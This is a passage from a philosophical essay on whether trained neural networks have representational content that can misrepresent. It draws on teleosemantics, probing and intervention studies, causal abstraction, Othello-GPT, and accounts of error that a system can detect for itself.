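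The sceptic can also object that a network's states have only derived content because people provided the labels. But people provide the feedback in many psychology experiments too. A volunteer may learn to press a different key for each of two pictures to earn points that the experimenter invented, and few would say that the volunteer's resulting states have only derived content. The feedback shapes these states, whatever anyone intended by it. If the annotators had carelessly labelled every ox a cow, training would have stabilised the answer "cow" for oxen too. Basing content on the feedback actually given is better than choosing the content "dog" because the teacher had dogs in mind.

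### Does gradient descent select anything?

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, recommends the teleosemantic approach to interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a trained network do. The speakers, John and Steve, say that most current methods look for a pattern of activation that appears when and only when horses are involved. If the network sometimes mistakes a cow at night for a horse, the pattern that really represents horses will fail this test. John suggests that training may have optimised the pattern to fire at horses, much as evolution optimised the heart to pump blood. Researchers would then have to study the pressures in training as well as the finished network. John is not convinced that purpose is ultimately the right notion, but thinks it at least gives researchers a way to tackle misrepresentation.

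*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) calls training a form of artificial selection but notes a crucial difference from evolution: mutations are random, whereas training moves the weights towards lower loss. Natural selection also needs competing variants, but gradient descent keeps adjusting a single network.

The single-weight classifier from the first section shows how trial and error differs from gradient descent. At $w = 0$ its average loss is 0.693 nats. Trial and error might build two variants, one with $w = 0.1$ and one with $w = -0.1$. Their losses are 0.649 and 0.739, so it keeps the first and discards the second. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss at $w = 0$, which is $-0.45$, and raises the weight without building either variant. *Semantics, Representations and Grammars for Deep Learning* (2015) draws a corresponding distinction in optimisation theory between procedures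 that obtain only a function's value at the point they try and those that also obtain its slope.

If a selected function requires rivals that lost, gradient descent produces no selected functions. The philosopher Justin Garson has argued for a looser notion, on which keeping some items and not others counts as selection even if nothing reproduces, but gradient descent doesn't fit that comfortably either. However, it is not clear why the rivals should matter, since the discarded variant with $w = -0.1$ contributes nothing to the resulting classifier. A function requires past effects to explain the present state, and here they do. The weight ends up near 2.94 because of how the classifier performed on the photographs at each earlier value.

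Shea requires only learning from feedback, not rivals, and he explicitly lets near misses count. An outcome close to the target can make the target more likely next time. A classifier that assigns a probability of 0.6 to "cow" for a photograph of a cow has nearly succeeded in this sense, and raising that probability to 0.7 reduces the loss on the photograph from 0.51 to 0.36 nats.

The nature of the feedback is a better reason for doubt. Shea denies that copying others counts as learning from feedback. During training, the algorithm compares a classifier's answers with targets that people wrote down beforehand and then changes the weights. The answers have no other consequences for the classifier. This is more than copying, since the change depends on the network's own error, but it is much less substantial feedback than the juice a monkey gets for reaching to the right place. Shea accepts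 money, tokens and approval as feedback without requiring an account of why they work, so a computed loss probably qualifies too.

### Pressure on a single unit

Shea assigns task functions to the whole system, not to its parts. One commenter on the LessWrong dialogue asks whether training puts pressure on any particular part. The commenter imagines a network that recognises objects perfectly but whose components respond to strange mixtures, such as horses, cows at night, submarines and the back legs of tarantulas.

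Backpropagation does put some pressure on each unit. For a single photograph, the slope for a weight leading into unit $n$ of layer $l$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_{nm}^{l}} = \delta_n^{l}\,a_m^{l-1}, \qquad \delta_n^{l} = g'(z_n^{l})\sum_k w_{kn}^{l+1}\,\delta_k^{l+1}$$

where $z_n^{l}$ is the weighted sum that enters the unit and $g'$ is the slope of the function $g$. The error signal $\delta_n^{l}$ measures how fast the loss on this photograph would rise if that sum grew a little. Every hidden unit has its own. *Semantics, Representations and Grammars for Deep Learning* describes the effect as aligning what different layers learn.

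But the second formula computes the unit's error signal entirely from the errors of the units after it, weighted by the strength of its connections to them. Suppose one unit fires at horses and submarines, another fires at horses and tarantulas, and the network answers "horse" only if both fire. The answer is always right, so the error signals are close to zero and there is little pressure on the first unit to stop firing at submarines. When it does fire at one, the network has made no error. The first unit is often wrong if it is treated as a horse detector, even though the two units together are never wrong.

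So training most clearly gives functions to whatever combination of units the network relies on to get its answer. Duede reaches a similar conclusion without teleosemantics. He sees no reason to expect single units to have definite contents in a distributed representation, where every unit takes part in representing everything. This is compatible with the teleosemantic view, since a pattern across many units can be a vehicle. But it makes the grass unit an unusually easy case, because that unit carries one cue alone. Another commenter warns that a researcher may find a "cat detector" that also responds to raccoons, while later layers correct its mistakes. The network as a whole would then be right about raccoons, even though the component looks wrong.

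### Responses that training never tested

The cow on the beach is a less novel case than it seems, because the training set contained 25 cows on sand. These photographs and the 25 of camels on grass pulled down the weight on the grass cue. At $w = 2.94$, each of these 50 photographs pulls with a strength of 0.95, for a total of 47.5. The other 950 pull the opposite way with a strength of 0.05 each, which also totals 47.5. Training penalised the failures, but the more numerous successes kept the weight positive, so it is natural to treat the beach photograph as a failure of the same kind.

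If the training set had no cows at night, it is harder to say that a network makes an error when it classifies one as a horse. One LessWrong commenter argues that if nobody's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, evolution never selected against taking one for a horse, so the brain region that does this might be a horse-or-cow-at-night detector that is working correctly.

A state does not acquire the function of producing a response just because nothing penalised that response. Similarly, a heart that stops because of a newly invented poison has malfunctioned, even though none of our ancestors encountered that poison. Firing at horses contributed to the detector's past successes, while firing at cows at night contributed to none, so adding those cows to the content explains nothing further about why the detector exists. Rupert notes that Shea also prefers relations to features that exist independently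 of the theorist over relations to features that somebody has constructed.

This reply doesn't work when two ordinary features always occurred together. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which applies philosophical theories of meaning to AI systems, sets out Fodor's version of the problem. If all and only flies are small, dark, flying things, then detecting flies and detecting small, dark, flying things look like the same biological function. The same problem arises if the photographs are changed so that all 500 cows stand on grass and all 500 camels on sand. The labels then match the background as well as they match the animals, and no step of gradient descent treats the two differently. Neander can still answer "grass", because that is what the unit responds to. Anyone who prefers "cow" has to appeal to the fact that the annotators chose the labels by looking at the animals. In the original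 set, the 50 exceptions put that fact into the training data. Without them, the content depends on what the annotators had in mind, as the sceptic said it would.

The commenter who raised the cow at night proposes looking to future selection instead, so that a response counts as a malfunction if later pressure would remove it. Shea rejects functions of this kind. Almost any outcome might turn out to be useful through some series of accidents, and what happens later cannot explain what a system does now. (Whether a system's own later corrections could supply content is a separate matter.)

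Another commenter would replace purpose with prediction. On this view, activating a horse state in response to a cow is a mistake if it leads to a false expectation, such as one about what a torch would reveal. This handles new cases well, along with distinctions that never mattered to survival, such as that between stars and comets. However, it moves the problem to the expectation, which needs its own correctness condition, and the cow classifier has no expectations about torches.

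### Weights without a history

If content depends on history, two physically identical systems can differ in content. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that a chance collision of particles in a swamp produces an exact physical replica of him. The replica, known as Swampman, talks and behaves just as Davidson would, but he has no ancestors and has learned nothing. Standard teleosemantic theories therefore imply that his states have no functions and are neither true nor false, which many people find very hard to believe.

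Gradient descent can bring the weight of the single-weight classifier to 2.94. An engineer with the table of 1,000 photographs could also calculate the logarithm of 19 and type it in, or a random number generator could produce the same value by chance. (It could in principle reproduce a larger trained network too, though for a million 16-bit weights the chance is one in $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$.) The three single-weight classifiers give the same answer to every photograph. Leaving the robustness condition aside, Shea's theory implies that the trained classifier has content of its own, the typed-in one has at most content derived from the engineer, and the random one has none.

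Copies are much less of a problem. A downloaded network has its particular weights because they produced a low loss when the original was trained, so the original's history also explains the copy. Swampman is different because his resemblance to Davidson is a coincidence.

Millikan and Neander reply that our intuitions about Swampman are mistaken, just as it would have been a mistake in 1700 to think that there could be water without H₂O. David Papineau, another defender of teleosemantics, says that his theory is about what content is in the actual world, so a merely possible Swampman does not threaten it. According to Landau and Keren, Shea answers that Swampman lacks settled content at first but acquires it as he interacts with the world and learns from feedback. The random classifier could acquire content in the same way if somebody went on training it, but not if its weights stayed fixed.

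How serious the objection is depends on what we want content for. Knowing their history does not help predict what the three classifiers will do next, and a researcher who has only the weights cannot tell them apart. But history does explain why the trained classifier has the weight it has. Biologists find the notion of offspring useful, even though being someone's offspring is also a matter of history and not of present structure. Rupert, however, doubts that the science of the mind should tie content to past success. He argues that its task is to explain patterns of behaviour, including many that are neither successes nor failures. For example, people who have seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to write "lamp" when asked to list furniture. The same point applies to networks, since researchers want to understand strange outputs that never lowered any loss.

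### Does the theory assume what it should explain?

Wu (2026) raises a different objection, about the starting point of teleosemantics. Wu accepts that natural selection itself involves no content. But the theory gives a selected state content only if something downstream uses the state in the right way, and Wu thinks that a system with such a use already represents. On Wu's reading, Dretske's account has the same gap, because a state can acquire the function of indicating something only if machinery is already in place to act on that state. Shea also requires a vehicle to be part of a suitable architecture. These theories may explain what a system's representations are about, but not how the system comes to have its first one.

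A deep network is a good test of this charge because we can inspect its starting point. Before training, the later layers already multiply the earlier layers' activations by random weights. This is a downstream connection, but nobody would say that it uses content. Shea can describe the training that follows entirely in terms of inputs, outputs, feedback and correlations. After training, the same connections rely on states whose relation to cows explains the network's success. If his conditions are sufficient for content, nothing in this process had to have content beforehand.

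Wu can answer that the sequence ends with a statistical encoding, which is useful but falls short of content until the later layers respond to what a state is about. The objection is then that the theory's conditions are too weak, not that they are circular. To meet it, a defender of content has to show how the later layers treat the state, and the history of training does not settle that.

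## Content fixed by how the network uses a state

We can also find out what a state represents by looking at what it does. On one family of views in the philosophy of mind, a state gets its content from its causal role, meaning what causes it and how it affects the rest of the system. If later layers classify a photograph as showing a cow whenever a certain state occurs, that is a reason to say the state represents cows, whatever its history. Deep networks are unusually easy to study this way because researchers can record and change any activation.

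The sceptic can accept everything that such studies find about causes and still dispute whether having a causal role means that a state can be wrong.

### Reading a state and changing it

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a feature from a network's activations. To find out whether a layer distinguishes nouns from verbs, they run many sentences through the network, record the layer's activations for each word and label the words. They then train the probe to predict the labels from the activations alone, without changing the network, and test it on new sentences.

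If $Z$ is the feature and $h$ the activations, the probe's average loss on new sentences sets a minimum for the mutual information:

$$I(Z;h) \;\ge\; H(Z) - L_{\text{probe}}$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the feature before anyone looks at the activations. If $H(Z)$ is 1 bit and the probe's loss is 0.29 bits, the activations carry at least 0.71 bits of information about the feature, as with the cow detectors. A probe's failure is much weaker evidence that the information is absent, because a better probe might find it.

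An intervention is a deliberate change to the activations while the network processes an input. Suppose a cow classifier has two hidden units, both of which are $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand. The output depends on the first unit with a weight of 2.94 and on the second with a weight of zero. A probe can decode grass perfectly from either unit, so it does not reveal which one the network uses. An intervention does reveal this, because setting the second unit to 0 for every photograph changes nothing, while setting the first to 0 gives every photograph a probability of 0.5 and raises the average loss from 0.199 to 0.693 nats.

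*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) likewise distinguishes the claim that a feature is readable in a network's activations from the claim that later computation uses it. Probing alone cannot establish the second claim.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input:

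1. **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
2. **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
3. **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property.

She takes these from existing theories, including Shea's varitel semantics, and offers them as building blocks rather than a definition. A "task" is a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is, such as the loss.

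In one of Harding's imagined cases, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. The criteria are meant to make such an explanation testable.

A successful probe meets the first criterion. To test for use, the researcher removes the information and checks whether the output gets worse. The change has to make every plausible probe for the property less certain while barely changing the results of probes for other properties. Otherwise, a researcher who meant to remove information about whether a noun is singular might also scramble information about sentence structure, and then attribute the worse output to the wrong property.

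The output also has to get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If it uses information about number, removing that information should bring both words close to 50%. A switch to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1% might also be a worse prediction, but it wouldn't be evidence about number, because the singular verb would still be far more probable than the plural.

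To test for misrepresentation, a researcher starts with an input on which the network failed. The researcher changes the activations so that the probes' outputs move towards the true value of the property, again leaving other properties alone, and checks whether the network's output improves. If BERT becomes more likely to accept the sentence once the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, its activations had misrepresented the word.

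In the example of the cow on the beach, whether an intervention corrects an error depends on which property the researcher chooses. In the single-weight classifier, the grass cue is at $-1$ and "cow" gets a probability of 0.05. Setting the cue to $+1$ raises this to 0.95. If the property is "cow", this change corrects the cue and repairs the output, but if the property is "grass", the cue was already correct. The rule about leaving other properties alone does not decide between them, because correcting the cue about cows makes it wrong about grass. Harding accepts that when researchers cannot separate two correlated properties, it may be genuinely indeterminate which one the activations represent.

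### Robust behaviour instead of success

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together enough for a state to represent a feature, and leaves open whether all of them are necessary:

- **Information:** the state carries information about the feature.
- **Exploitability:** the system can use that information.
- **Behaviour:** using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature.
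- **Role:** the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Yetman illustrates them with a paper map of Toronto. If its owner could only use it to soak up spilled milk, the information on it would not be exploitable. The map also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but it does not represent the ink, because nothing the owner does with it relates to ink.

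Probes provide evidence about whether a state carries information about a feature and whether the network could exploit that information. If a small linear probe can decode a feature, a much larger network probably can too. Interventions provide evidence about how a state affects behaviour and what role it plays in the network. Yetman describes an experiment on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet in which Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a pattern of activation linked to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held the pattern at ten times its original value, the model mentioned the bridge where it had not before, and even identified itself as the bridge.

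An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret, because networks often contain redundant parts. If the two grass units each had a weight of 1.47, holding one at 0 would lower the probability of "cow" for a grassy photograph from 0.95 to 0.81, so the network would still answer "cow" even though both units contribute to that answer.

Yetman calls behaviour robust if small changes in the conditions do not disrupt it. Shea ties correct representation to success, which Yetman thinks is too strong. Suppose the map's owner lines up its compass rose the wrong way round and takes only half the right turns it indicates. He will reliably get lost, but he still has a map. The same representation can support robust success or robust failure, depending on the procedure that uses it.

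Yetman also drops Harding's third criterion. A map that shows Toronto's highways correctly and everything else wrongly will serve a driver who stays on the highways as well as a perfect map would. So whether a map is accurate does not by itself explain whether its user succeeds or fails. This is a good reason to doubt a simple link between error and poor performance, but it doesn't remove the need for a satisfaction condition. The highway map is a counterexample only because most of it is inaccurate, and something can be inaccurate only if there is a condition it fails to meet.

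The four conditions do not supply that condition. The noisy shape detector carries information about cows, but it carries more about the unnamed category of images that set it off. The classifier's answers depend on the detector, so they vary with both. To say that the detector represents cows, one must already regard the answers as behaviour related to cows. Yetman claims only that some networks process representations, and does not claim to explain what fixes the content of a network's states.

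The same gap appears in real probing experiments. Yetman reports that Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of the language model LLaMA. The probes were right on between 72.2% and 97.3% of statements, depending on the data set. On negated versions of the statements, their accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had found some other feature that correlated with truth in the original data. Yetman replies that the activations still carried information about truth, if only indirectly. This is correct, but the activations could still represent either truth or the other feature.

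### Swapping a state between two inputs

Causal abstraction is a method for testing a hypothesis about a whole computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to say when a network implements an algorithm. Their main example is a task from psychology in which the input is a pair of shapes followed by a pair of faces, and the answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or differ in both pairs.

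An obvious algorithm has three steps: check whether the shapes match, check whether the faces match, and compare the two results. Written as a causal model, it predicts the answer for every input, and also what would happen if somebody changed one of the intermediate results. Suppose the hypothesis is that a certain hidden state in the network holds the result for the faces. An interchange intervention tests it as follows:

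1. Run the network on a square, a circle and two smiling faces. The shapes differ and the faces match, so the answer is "no".
2. Run it on two squares, a smile and a frown. The shapes match and the faces differ, so the answer is "no" again. Record the hidden state.
3. Run the first input again, but replace its hidden state with the recorded one.
4. Make the same change in the causal model and compare the answers.

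| Run | Shapes match | Faces match | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | No | Yes | No |
| Second input | Yes | No | No |
| First input with the second's face result | No | No | Yes |

If the network now outputs "yes", which it did for neither input alone, it matches the causal model's prediction. A probe could not have shown this. One match might be luck, so researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs.

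In an earlier experiment with a trained network, Geiger and other colleagues could not match the steps of the algorithm to groups of units. They succeeded after rotating the activation space, which replaces individual units with weighted mixtures of units. The vehicle of "the faces match" was therefore a direction in this space rather than a single unit.

But the method's results depend heavily on which transformations it allows. Geiger and colleagues discuss a theorem by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that applies when any transformation is allowed. If a network solves the task, is large enough and loses almost no information between layers, then for any algorithm that solves the task, some transformation makes the network an implementation of that algorithm. These transformations are extremely complicated, and Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding them in practice. But because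 they exist, a network's causal structure alone does not determine a single set of contents.

Geiger and colleagues accept this permissive notion of implementation, but add that not every implementation is a good explanation, because a good explanation should predict what happens with new inputs. For example, if a child really compares two results, she should still manage the task when up and down arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell the arrows apart. This is a sensible way to choose between descriptions of a network, though it makes the choice depend partly on what the researcher wants to predict.

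### A network that nearly follows the algorithm

The algorithm gives a natural description of one kind of error. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the algorithm for every pair of inputs but one. The inputs in that pair are different, but they put the network into the state that normally occurs when the inputs are the same, so it gives the wrong answer. It seems right to say that the network misrepresented the two inputs as the same, and that this explains its answer.

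Suppose there are ten facial expressions, which make 100 ordered pairs. The network handles 98 of them correctly but treats a smile and a smirk as a match, in either order. Under the original algorithm, the hidden state means "the faces match" and is wrong twice. A rival algorithm checks whether the faces either match or are a smile and a smirk. It fits the network's output on all 100 pairs, and under it the state is never wrong.

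This is the disjunction problem again. Interventions cannot solve it, because the rival also correctly predicts the result of every swap. Under Geiger and colleagues' definition, the network strictly implements the rival and only approximates the original.

They suggest two reasons for preferring the original algorithm anyway. The first is that the system containing the network might treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, in which case the original describes what the network is moving towards. But the case as described includes no corrections, and whether a system's own corrections can determine content is a large question. The second reason is that simpler algorithms are likely to predict behaviour better in general. Researchers who add an exception for every oddity in a small sample will often predict badly. But once tests have shown that this network reliably confuses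 smiles with smirks, the algorithm with the exception predicts its behaviour better than the simple one. Simplicity may justify calling the confusion an error while the evidence is limited, but it would be odd if the confusion stopped being an error when the evidence improved.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known test of these ideas on a trained network uses the board game Othello. As Yetman recounts, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on millions of game transcripts. Each transcript listed only the moves, such as A4, E6 and B3, without describing the rules or the board. The network learned to continue the lists, and at its best 99.99% of its moves were legal.

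The network might have memorised sequences of moves. To check, Li and colleagues retrained it on data that lacked a quarter of the game tree (the branching set of all possible games), then tested it on ordinary games. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, so memorisation is a poor explanation.

Li and colleagues also trained probes to read off whether each square was black, white or empty, but only non-linear probes succeeded. Nanda and colleagues (2023) instead used the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player about to move. With these labels, a linear probe could read the board. The change makes sense because the legal moves depend on whose turn it is. The result also shows that a probe can miss a feature because the researcher described it in the wrong terms.

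Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network used this board state by adding a vector to the activations at each layer. The vector changed a chosen square from "yours" to "mine" or the reverse, and the predicted moves changed to fit the edited board.

An early position shows what such an edit should do. In Othello, a player must place a disc so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between it and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour. White starts on D4 and E5, and Black on D5 and E4. If Black opens with D3, the disc on D4 turns black, and White can reply at C3, C5 or E3. If we then edit the network's board state so that D4 is white, the legal replies on the edited board are C5, D2, D6, E3 and F4. A network that uses its board state should stop predicting C3 and start predicting D2, D6 and F4, although the transcript has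 not changed.

Yetman concludes that these states meet all four conditions. This is reasonable as a claim about information and use, and a sceptic could no longer hold that the network contains only correlations between successive moves. But the edits changed a board state that matched the game into one that didn't, so they tested only whether the network uses the state. Harding's test for misrepresentation would involve taking one of the rare illegal moves, correcting the board state and checking whether the move became legal.

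In the example, the satisfaction condition of the edited board state would be that D4 belongs to the player about to move. This condition fails after Black's opening. The moves and the rules determine this, even if no one has a physical board. If the edited state has this content, it is false, and that explains why the network predicts an illegal move at D2.

This account is attractive, but it relies on comparing the state with the actual game. The edited network does exactly what it would do if its board state were correct, and nothing in the causal chain from that state to the predicted move distinguishes it from a correct one. One could say that the state only makes five moves more likely and describes nothing. The training data gives a reason to reject that, since every move in the transcripts was legal and the loss rises when the network gives probability to illegal moves. But that reason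 depends on the network's history, not on how it now uses the state.

Errors late in the game raise a problem for Harding's test. Nanda and colleagues found that the network then often works out its next move before it has computed the board. Almost every empty square is a legal move by that stage, so the prediction depends less on the board. If the board state were wrong about one disc, correcting it might not improve the prediction, and the test would find no misrepresentation, even though the state would surely be as wrong about that disc as it would have been earlier. Harding herself says that misrepresentation usually, though not always, harms performance, so her test is better treated as a way to detect some errors than as a definition of error. Yetman's approach handles these cases better, because it makes representation of the board depend on what the state does across many positions.

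### Where the standard of error comes from

Harding's third criterion, misrepresentation, requires a standard for the system's output that neither mutual information nor causal influence provides. The criterion may seem to follow from the other two, because a system that relies on imperfect information will sometimes be misled, but "misled" assumes such a standard. In Harding's account the standard comes from the task, which she stipulates. Her criterion of use already mentions the task, so the standard is in place before misrepresentation comes up.

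The single-weight classifier is wrong about the cow on the beach if we score it by the animal in the photograph. If we instead score it by the background, counting the output "cow" as "pasture", it is right about the beach photograph and every training photograph. Its weights, its activations and the effects of any intervention are the same under both scorings, so the causal role of the grass cue cannot determine whether the classifier made an error.

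Harding has a fair reason for stipulating the task. If networks can represent the world, researchers still need a way to find out which features a given network represents. If networks cannot, the explanations would still be useful and we would need to understand why. Her criteria serve that purpose well, but they do not rebut the sceptic's claim that people supply the standard by which a network's states count as errors.

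Researchers in different fields also disagree about how much of this a representation needs. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguishes three levels. The first, common in machine learning, matches the crude covariation theory and so does not allow for misrepresentation. For example, someone who puts on glasses that swap left and right will reach to the wrong side of a cup, but the states in her visual system carry as much information about the cup as before.

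At the second level, the information must also be relevant to a goal or stored in a format that the system could use. Neuroscientists often work at this level when they train decoders on recordings of brain activity. Baker and colleagues give the example of electrical outlets that look like faces. If a brain area responded identically to outlets and faces, its response to an outlet would be an error only if we add that the area's task is to find other people.

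The third level requires that the state affect what the system does. Many philosophers use this notion, and researchers who study the inner workings of language models increasingly use it too. When a robot's hand closes on empty air, the misrepresentation is the state that made it act as if an object were there. The third level can therefore identify the cause of a particular mistake, which the second level cannot. But Baker and colleagues say that conclusions about content still depend on assumptions about the system's goals. The unsettled dispute over the frog's state is one of their examples.

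The levels describe how people use the word "representation", and a researcher may use more than one. At a conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which level they used when thinking about representations and which they used when publishing. Some used a lower level in their publications than in their thinking, and nobody did the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that when a paper reports only a correlation, its author may well believe that the network or brain uses the state.

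Baker and colleagues think that because there are so many legitimate notions of representation, it matters less which of them is "really" representation. A sceptic can agree and still ask whose goals make a state wrong. On their account, the user of a representation is whatever process takes the state as input and performs the task in question, and the content can change with the user. An engineer could connect the grass unit to a second program that sorts photographs by landscape. Given a picture of the cow on the beach, the unit's failure to fire would simultaneously be a mistake in the cow classifier and correct in the landscape program.

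## Errors the system itself can detect

If the same unit can be wrong for one program and right for another, we need to decide whose standard counts. Bickhard argues in *Interaction and Representation* that it must be the system's own. Under his criterion of system-detectable error, a state represents something for a system only if the system could, at least in principle, find out that the state is in error. This is stricter than premise 1, which requires only that a satisfaction condition can fail.

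Bickhard thinks the main theories of content don't address the demand that a system be able to detect its own errors. Applying Fodor's test, on which cows at night trigger the horse state only because horses do, requires knowing about the state, the cows and the horses, and comparing them. An outside observer can do this, but the animal can't. Theories based on history have the same problem. A frog knows nothing about what its ancestors ate, so it can't compare that history with the pebble in front of it.

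Bickhard also argues that an abnormal cause is not enough for misrepresentation. When a signalling molecule binds to a cell's receptor, it triggers activity in the cell that evolved as a response to it. A poison that mimics the molecule can trigger the same activity, and only because the molecule can. This fits Fodor's pattern exactly, but Bickhard considers it only a malfunction, because nothing in the cell represents the molecule.

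An obvious reply to Bickhard is that a system can be wrong without finding out. For example, someone who dies believing a false rumour was still wrong. Bickhard can allow for this case, because she could have found out. His better argument is about learning. An error that makes no difference inside a system cannot guide how the system changes. This is a good reason to think that explaining learning requires detectable errors, but it doesn't show that undetectable errors are not errors.

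### An outcome that fails to arrive

A frog that sees a fly could flick its tongue, but if it also sees the shadow of a hawk, it would do better to jump into the water. To choose, it needs something that indicates which actions are available and where each would lead. If that meant representing the results in the outside world, the account would be circular. Bickhard therefore uses only internal results, and describes the arrangement in terms borrowed from computing:

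1. A pointer marks a routine, such as flicking the tongue and eating, as available now.
2. Another pointer links the routine to an internal state that should follow.
3. The system runs the routine.
4. It either enters that state or does not, and the difference can affect what it does next.

The expected state follows only if the surroundings are a certain way. That requirement is the satisfaction condition, which the frog does not represent explicitly. The frog represents an opportunity to flick its tongue and eat, rather than a fly. The state that covaries with flies only helps to set up the pointer, and Bickhard gives trained neural networks the same supporting role. They sort input patterns but do not represent anything as the source of those patterns.

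Bickhard says that the disjunction problem does not arise for his theory. The condition can fail, but a pellet would meet it by sliding down the frog's throat and producing the same internal state as a fly. The content therefore covers both flies and such pellets. Bickhard accepts that such states leave open exactly what they pick out and counts this as a strength. The drawback is that his theory makes error possible without giving the frog's state the content "fly".

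The word "should" in the second step also needs a basis, and Bickhard does not want to base it on history. He proposes that a process serves a function if it helps to keep the system going, as a flame's heat keeps the fuel hot enough to burn. On this view, the heart of a lion that popped into existence would have a function straight away, so Swampman is no problem. Bickhard contrasts the flame with a chemical bath that lasts only as long as something outside supplies the chemicals. An image classifier seems closer to the bath, since it receives electricity whether or not it recognises cows. Bickhard does not rule out machines that represent things, and his *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content* derives representation from fairly simple principles of interactive organisation. But a machine could follow all four steps and still do nothing to keep itself running.

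### Expectations and inconsistencies

In *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms* (2015), the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski applies a similar idea to rats that evaluate possible routes before taking one. Suppose a rat stops at a fork in a maze and expects food at the end of the left arm. The expectation's satisfaction condition is that there is food there. If the rat runs left and finds none, the expectation conflicts with what the rat then sees and smells. The rat could not see the end of the arm from the fork, so the content of its expectation was not simply whatever was stimulating it at the time.

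In *Meaning from matching*, Mamak and Miłkowski (2025) extend this to inconsistencies between several sources of information. They say that a representational mechanism refers to a target, identifies some of its characteristics and evaluates the information it has about them. A typewriter responds to every keystroke but doesn't evaluate any information, so it represents nothing. Evaluation requires at least two pieces of information that the mechanism can compare.

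Their account starts from correspondences between two classifications. A classification $A$ sorts particular things, called tokens, into types, and $x \models_A a$ means that token $x$ is of type $a$. A perfect correspondence between $A$ and $B$ consists of a function $f^{\wedge}$ from the types of $A$ to the types of $B$, and a function $f^{\vee}$ from the tokens of $B$ back to the tokens of $A$, such that for every $a$ and $b$

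$$f^{\vee}(b) \models_A a \quad \text{if and only if} \quad b \models_B f^{\wedge}(a)$$

In the cow example, let $A$ sort the grass unit's activations into "on" and "off", and let $B$ sort photographs into "cow" and "camel". The first function matches "on" with "cow" and "off" with "camel". The second maps each photograph to the activation it causes. The condition then holds for 950 of the 1,000 photographs. If $B$ sorts the photographs into "grass" and "sand" instead, it holds for all 1,000. Mamak and Miłkowski allow partial correspondences and stress that one vehicle can take part in several at once. So a correspondence alone does not determine the unit's content, and the account must rely heavily on the comparison between channels to do so.

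Suppose a network contains both the grass unit and the noisy shape detector, and a third unit that fires whenever they disagree. If the two cues err independently, they will disagree on about 95 of the 1,000 photographs. The background is misleading in half of these cases and the shape detector is mistaken in the other half, so the third unit's signal does not show which cue is wrong. On two or three other photographs, both cues are wrong, so they agree and the third unit does not fire.

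A more serious difficulty is that the two units contradict each other only if both are about the animal. For a camel standing in a pasture, "grass here" and "no cow shape here" are both true. The third unit therefore detects an error only if the other two are already about the animal. Mamak and Miłkowski could reply that the network treats both units as evidence for the same verdict. That reply is reasonable, but it makes content depend on how the network uses the units as well as on the inconsistency. Mamak and Miłkowski claim only that the errors a system can detect must constrain what we say its states represent.

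### What a learner would do after a mistake

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, adds that the system must be disposed to revise the state so that the error becomes less likely. The direction of those revisions determines the state's content. Suppose a state currently responds to a set of features $F$ in some environment. Its content is the property $F^{+}$ that properly working error correction would very probably make it track better, if it changed the state at all.

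Buckner illustrates this with Gluck and Myers's model of the hippocampus. This network takes in a stream of processed sensory signals, predicts what will come next, and uses the difference between the prediction and what arrives to adjust its weights. It learns to separate situations that lead to different outcomes and, because it has few hidden units, to merge those that lead to the same outcome. Over time its states settle on clusters of features that reliably occur together, which in a simple animal's surroundings are often natural kinds.

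When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she called it a big kitty. She had never been better at telling cats from tigers, so we can't explain why this was a mistake by pointing to an earlier period of correct use. But children who make this mistake reliably learn the difference, so on Buckner's theory her mental state already meant "cat", and she was wrong about the tiger.

The same reasoning applies to the state that fires at horses and, one dark night, at a cow. On a history-based theory, earlier encounters determine what the state represents. On Buckner's theory, this depends on what would happen if the learner went closer. The learner would expect a mane and a neigh but would find that the animal had horns and mooed. If such failed expectations would lead the learner to stop the state from firing at cows, then the state meant "horse" all along and its response to the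 cow was an error.

Two learners with the same past can therefore differ in content. A learner that would keep mistaking cows for horses indefinitely lacks the content "horse". As Buckner puts it, "fool me once, shame on you; fool me indefinitely, shame on my contents". Content also depends on the learner's surroundings. If a small animal only ever needs to predict whether something large will tread on it, horses and cows lead to the same outcome. Learning would then merge them, and the animal's state would mean something like "large hoofed animal" even in daylight.

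Buckner's theory largely avoids Shea's objection to functions based on the future, because it counts only the most likely course of revision, given how the learner works and what its environment is like. Buckner also considers the objection that his theory is circular, because a learner could recognise an error only if it already knew what its state was about. He replies with the example of a plastic duck, which triggers the learner's duck state, so the learner expects quacking and feathers. When these don't appear, the learner can register a failure without knowing that its state is about ducks.

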